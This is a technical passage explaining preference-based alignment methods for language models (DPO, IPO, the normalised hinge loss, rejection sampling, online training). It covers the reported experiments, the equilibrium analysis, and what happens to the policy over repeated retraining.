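where r is the candidate's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted. With β = 0.5, a candidate 0.5 below the best has a 37 per cent chance, and one 2 below has a 2 per cent chance. Sampling stops after eight acceptances, and the ranking model labels pairs of the accepted responses.

At β = 0, the method keeps only the highest-scoring candidates, so it relies entirely on the ranking model. With a very large β, it accepts every candidate. Liu and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best of the four values they tried for sampling, but they used 0.05 in the loss, which makes the target policy much further from the SFT model. The sampled pairs therefore come from a distribution between the SFT model and the target policy.

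They tested each loss with each of three sources of pairs, using a policy with 770 million parameters. The table gives win rates against the SFT target texts, with PaLM 2-L as the judge.

| Source of pairs | Summaries: DPO | Summaries: normalised hinge | Dialogue: DPO | Dialogue: normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 67.7% | 66.6% | 24.0% | 22.9% |
| Samples from the SFT model | 69.0% | 68.5% | 39.6% | 36.0% |
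| Rejection sampling | 71.9% | 70.8% | 41.0% | 38.6% |

Moving from human comparisons to rejection sampling added about 4 points on summaries and 16 to 17 on dialogue. Changing the loss changed results by at most 1.1 points on summaries and 3.6 on dialogue.

Part of the gain may come from the labels. Each human comparison records one person's choice, while an 11-billion-parameter ranking model labelled all the sampled pairs. Moving from SFT samples to rejection sampling changes only the responses, and this added 1.4 to 2.8 points, roughly as much as changing the loss.

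Human raters also preferred the policies trained on rejection samples. Shown one summary from each source, they chose the one from these policies 48 per cent of the time with DPO's loss and 46 per cent with the normalised hinge. The policies trained on human comparisons came second, with 21 per cent under both losses, and those trained on SFT samples came last, with 10 and 11 per cent respectively. PaLM 2-L had ranked the last two in the opposite order.

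When an 11-billion-parameter policy was trained with DPO's loss, pairs from rejection sampling gave results only 1 point better than human comparisons on summaries, but still 17 points better on dialogue. The source of the pairs can therefore still matter with a larger policy.

### Fresh responses at every step

Rejection sampling collects its responses before training. An online method samples two responses from the current policy at each step, asks a judge which is better, and applies the same loss as the offline method. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge and made online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC. In human evaluations, the online versions did better than both the offline versions and RLHF. Guo and colleagues ran these tests on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, showing that the benefit of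 fresh samples is not specific to one loss or one dataset.

It is less obvious why fresh samples help when the model labelling them was trained only on the same stored pairs. Tang and colleagues investigated this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using IPO's loss in all but one set of experiments. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled four datasets. The offline policy trained directly on these labels, while a proxy preference model trained on the same data labelled the online policy's samples.

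Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The advantage was clearest on summaries and helpfulness. Tuning is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the offline results pool several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

One explanation is that online training covers a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly, but training on them in random order gave little improvement over the original dataset, except on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, so the responses need to come from roughly the current policy.

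Better responses did not close the gap either. An offline policy trained on pairs from the final online policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the answers in those pairs were much better than the SFT model's. This is consistent with the losses depending only on the difference between the two responses in a pair. Training on two excellent answers teaches the policy which one is better, but the loss does not require it to make both more likely than the mediocre answers it now gives.

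Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model. Such pairs compare the kind of response the policy already writes with an alternative, so they correct its actual behaviour. Making the two responses more different did not help by itself.

The study also tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are less accurate at classifying preference pairs. The proxy preference model classified pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size. But among offline policies, accuracy on the dataset had little relation to response quality, and online policies wrote better responses than offline ones despite classifying fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly.

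The gap between online and offline training also persisted on most datasets when SFT on the better response of each pair replaced IPO's loss. With SFT, however, training offline on shuffled pairs from an online run worked about as well as training online. Wider coverage may therefore be enough for a loss that directly raises the probability of good responses.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. All of these results were measured on training prompts, with a model's preferences as the true standard, and the comparison at equal KL excludes the extra computation that sampling needs.

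### What online IPO converges to

Offline IPO maximises the average chance of beating the responses in a dataset. Once the policy supplies both responses, the opponent changes as the policy does. Calandriello and colleagues show that online IPO stops moving when

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π)/τ)

where P(y beats π) is the chance that y beats a response sampled from the policy itself. This is offline IPO's formula with the policy in the place of the dataset's authors.

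The same policy solves a game between two players, who each choose a policy. A player who chooses π against an opponent who chooses π′ receives

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the last term is a constant and the best reply is the offline IPO solution against that opponent. A policy that is the best reply to itself therefore gives an equilibrium when both players use it. Under the preference model, it also wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy that is no further from the reference model in KL divergence.

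The difference matters when ranking responses by average win rate gives a different order from comparing them head to head. Suppose judges prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, and B to C 95 per cent. The reference model gives the three responses equal probability, and τ is 0.1. If the dataset also contains them equally often, offline IPO's optimal policy gives A, B and C about 37, 60 and 3 per cent. B comes first because it beats C so often, although most judges prefer A to B. Online IPO converges to about 64, 31 and 6 per cent, because the policy seldom produces C and B's wins over C therefore have little weight in the average.

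Online DPO generally has a different solution. With only two responses, the two methods agree only if judges are evenly split. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the RLHF solution is the optimum for offline DPO and a stopping point for online DPO. Fresh samples then help DPO reach its target but do not change it.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on news summaries, using a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion. The preference model's probability for each pair split the label between the two responses, so DPO no longer had an infinite target. They chose each method's settings on separate prompts, trained it with three random seeds, and had PaLM 2 judge the results.

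| Online method | Win rate against IPO | Against DPO | Against normalised hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | – | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| DPO | 39.2% | – | 49.3% |
| Normalised hinge | 39.2% | 50.7% | – |

The standard deviation across pairs of seeds was 2.5 to 4 points, so IPO's lead is larger than the variation between runs. This is also the strongest result for IPO in any direct comparison of the three losses. However, the experiment used only one task and one small model, and several of the researchers had also invented IPO. The experiment did not measure how close any policy came to a Nash equilibrium, so it does not show that the equilibrium explains IPO's lead.

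This result complicates the claim that the source of responses matters more than the loss. For offline training, the claim is well supported on dialogue, where new pairs raised win rates by 16 to 17 points and changing the loss moved them by less than four. On summaries, both effects were small. Under online training, the loss appears to matter too. The 61 per cent figure comes from comparing two policies directly, so it is not directly comparable with win rates against fixed texts. A developer with stored pairs from other models would probably gain more by collecting responses from their own model than by replacing DPO with IPO or the hinge loss. They could test IPO once they have fresh samples.

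### Sampling and repeated retraining

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* how the choice of responses affects IPO's optimum. No fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank a response first when it beats every other. For any set of preferences with such a response, some distribution puts it first, and their proof uses distributions that favour better responses. The ranking is the same for every distribution if the preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y and at least as often as Y beats Z. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but the example with A, B and C does not.

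Sampling still affects how far apart the responses end up. Suppose A beats B 70 per cent of the time and both beat C 99 per cent of the time. If C makes up 90 per cent of the dataset and A and B 5 per cent each, the average win rates of A and B differ by only 0.02. With τ = 0.1, IPO multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.2. If the dataset contains only A and B in equal numbers, the win rates differ by 0.2 and IPO multiplies the odds by 7.4. Training on data from a better policy therefore helps IPO distinguish between good answers, but reduces variety.

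That effect can build up when developers retrain on each new model's responses. Chen and colleagues model repeated rounds of training, with the policy reaching IPO's optimum in each round. In every round, a share λ of the responses comes from the current policy. The parameter α sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for one that developers replace every round.

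With strongly transitive preferences, more freshly sampled responses, a smaller τ or a higher α can concentrate the policy on one answer. Suppose there are only two responses, 80 per cent of judges prefer the first, and τ = 1. If the reference model is fixed and gives each response a probability of 50 per cent, IPO gives the first response 57 per cent however many times developers retrain. If they replace the reference with the newly trained policy after every round, each round adds 0.3 to the gap in log-probability between the two responses. The first response then has a probability of 95 per cent after ten rounds and 99.8 per cent after 20.

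Circular preferences can instead make the policy oscillate. If each of three responses beats the next with probability ½ + a, and the original reference model and the fixed part of the data are uniform, the balanced policy is unstable when

α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1

With a = 0.4, a fixed reference and only new responses, the policy oscillates if τ is below about 0.23. It is guaranteed to converge from any starting point if τ is above about 0.35. The stopping point is the equilibrium that online IPO seeks, but a full round of retraining can overshoot it. DPO shows the same two kinds of failure, so changing the loss does not remove them. Keeping some older responses, strengthening the penalty or using a more stable reference model makes oscillation less likely.

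Chen and colleagues tested the predictions on human ratings from the public HelpSteer dataset, using four responses per prompt. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, higher α and λ/τ produced larger oscillations in 118 preference sets that contained cycles, and more concentrated policies in 4,924 strongly transitive sets. The cycles may be partly artificial, because the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality. Each simulated policy was a list of four probabilities, with no shared parameters or unseen responses, so the thresholds may differ for language models.
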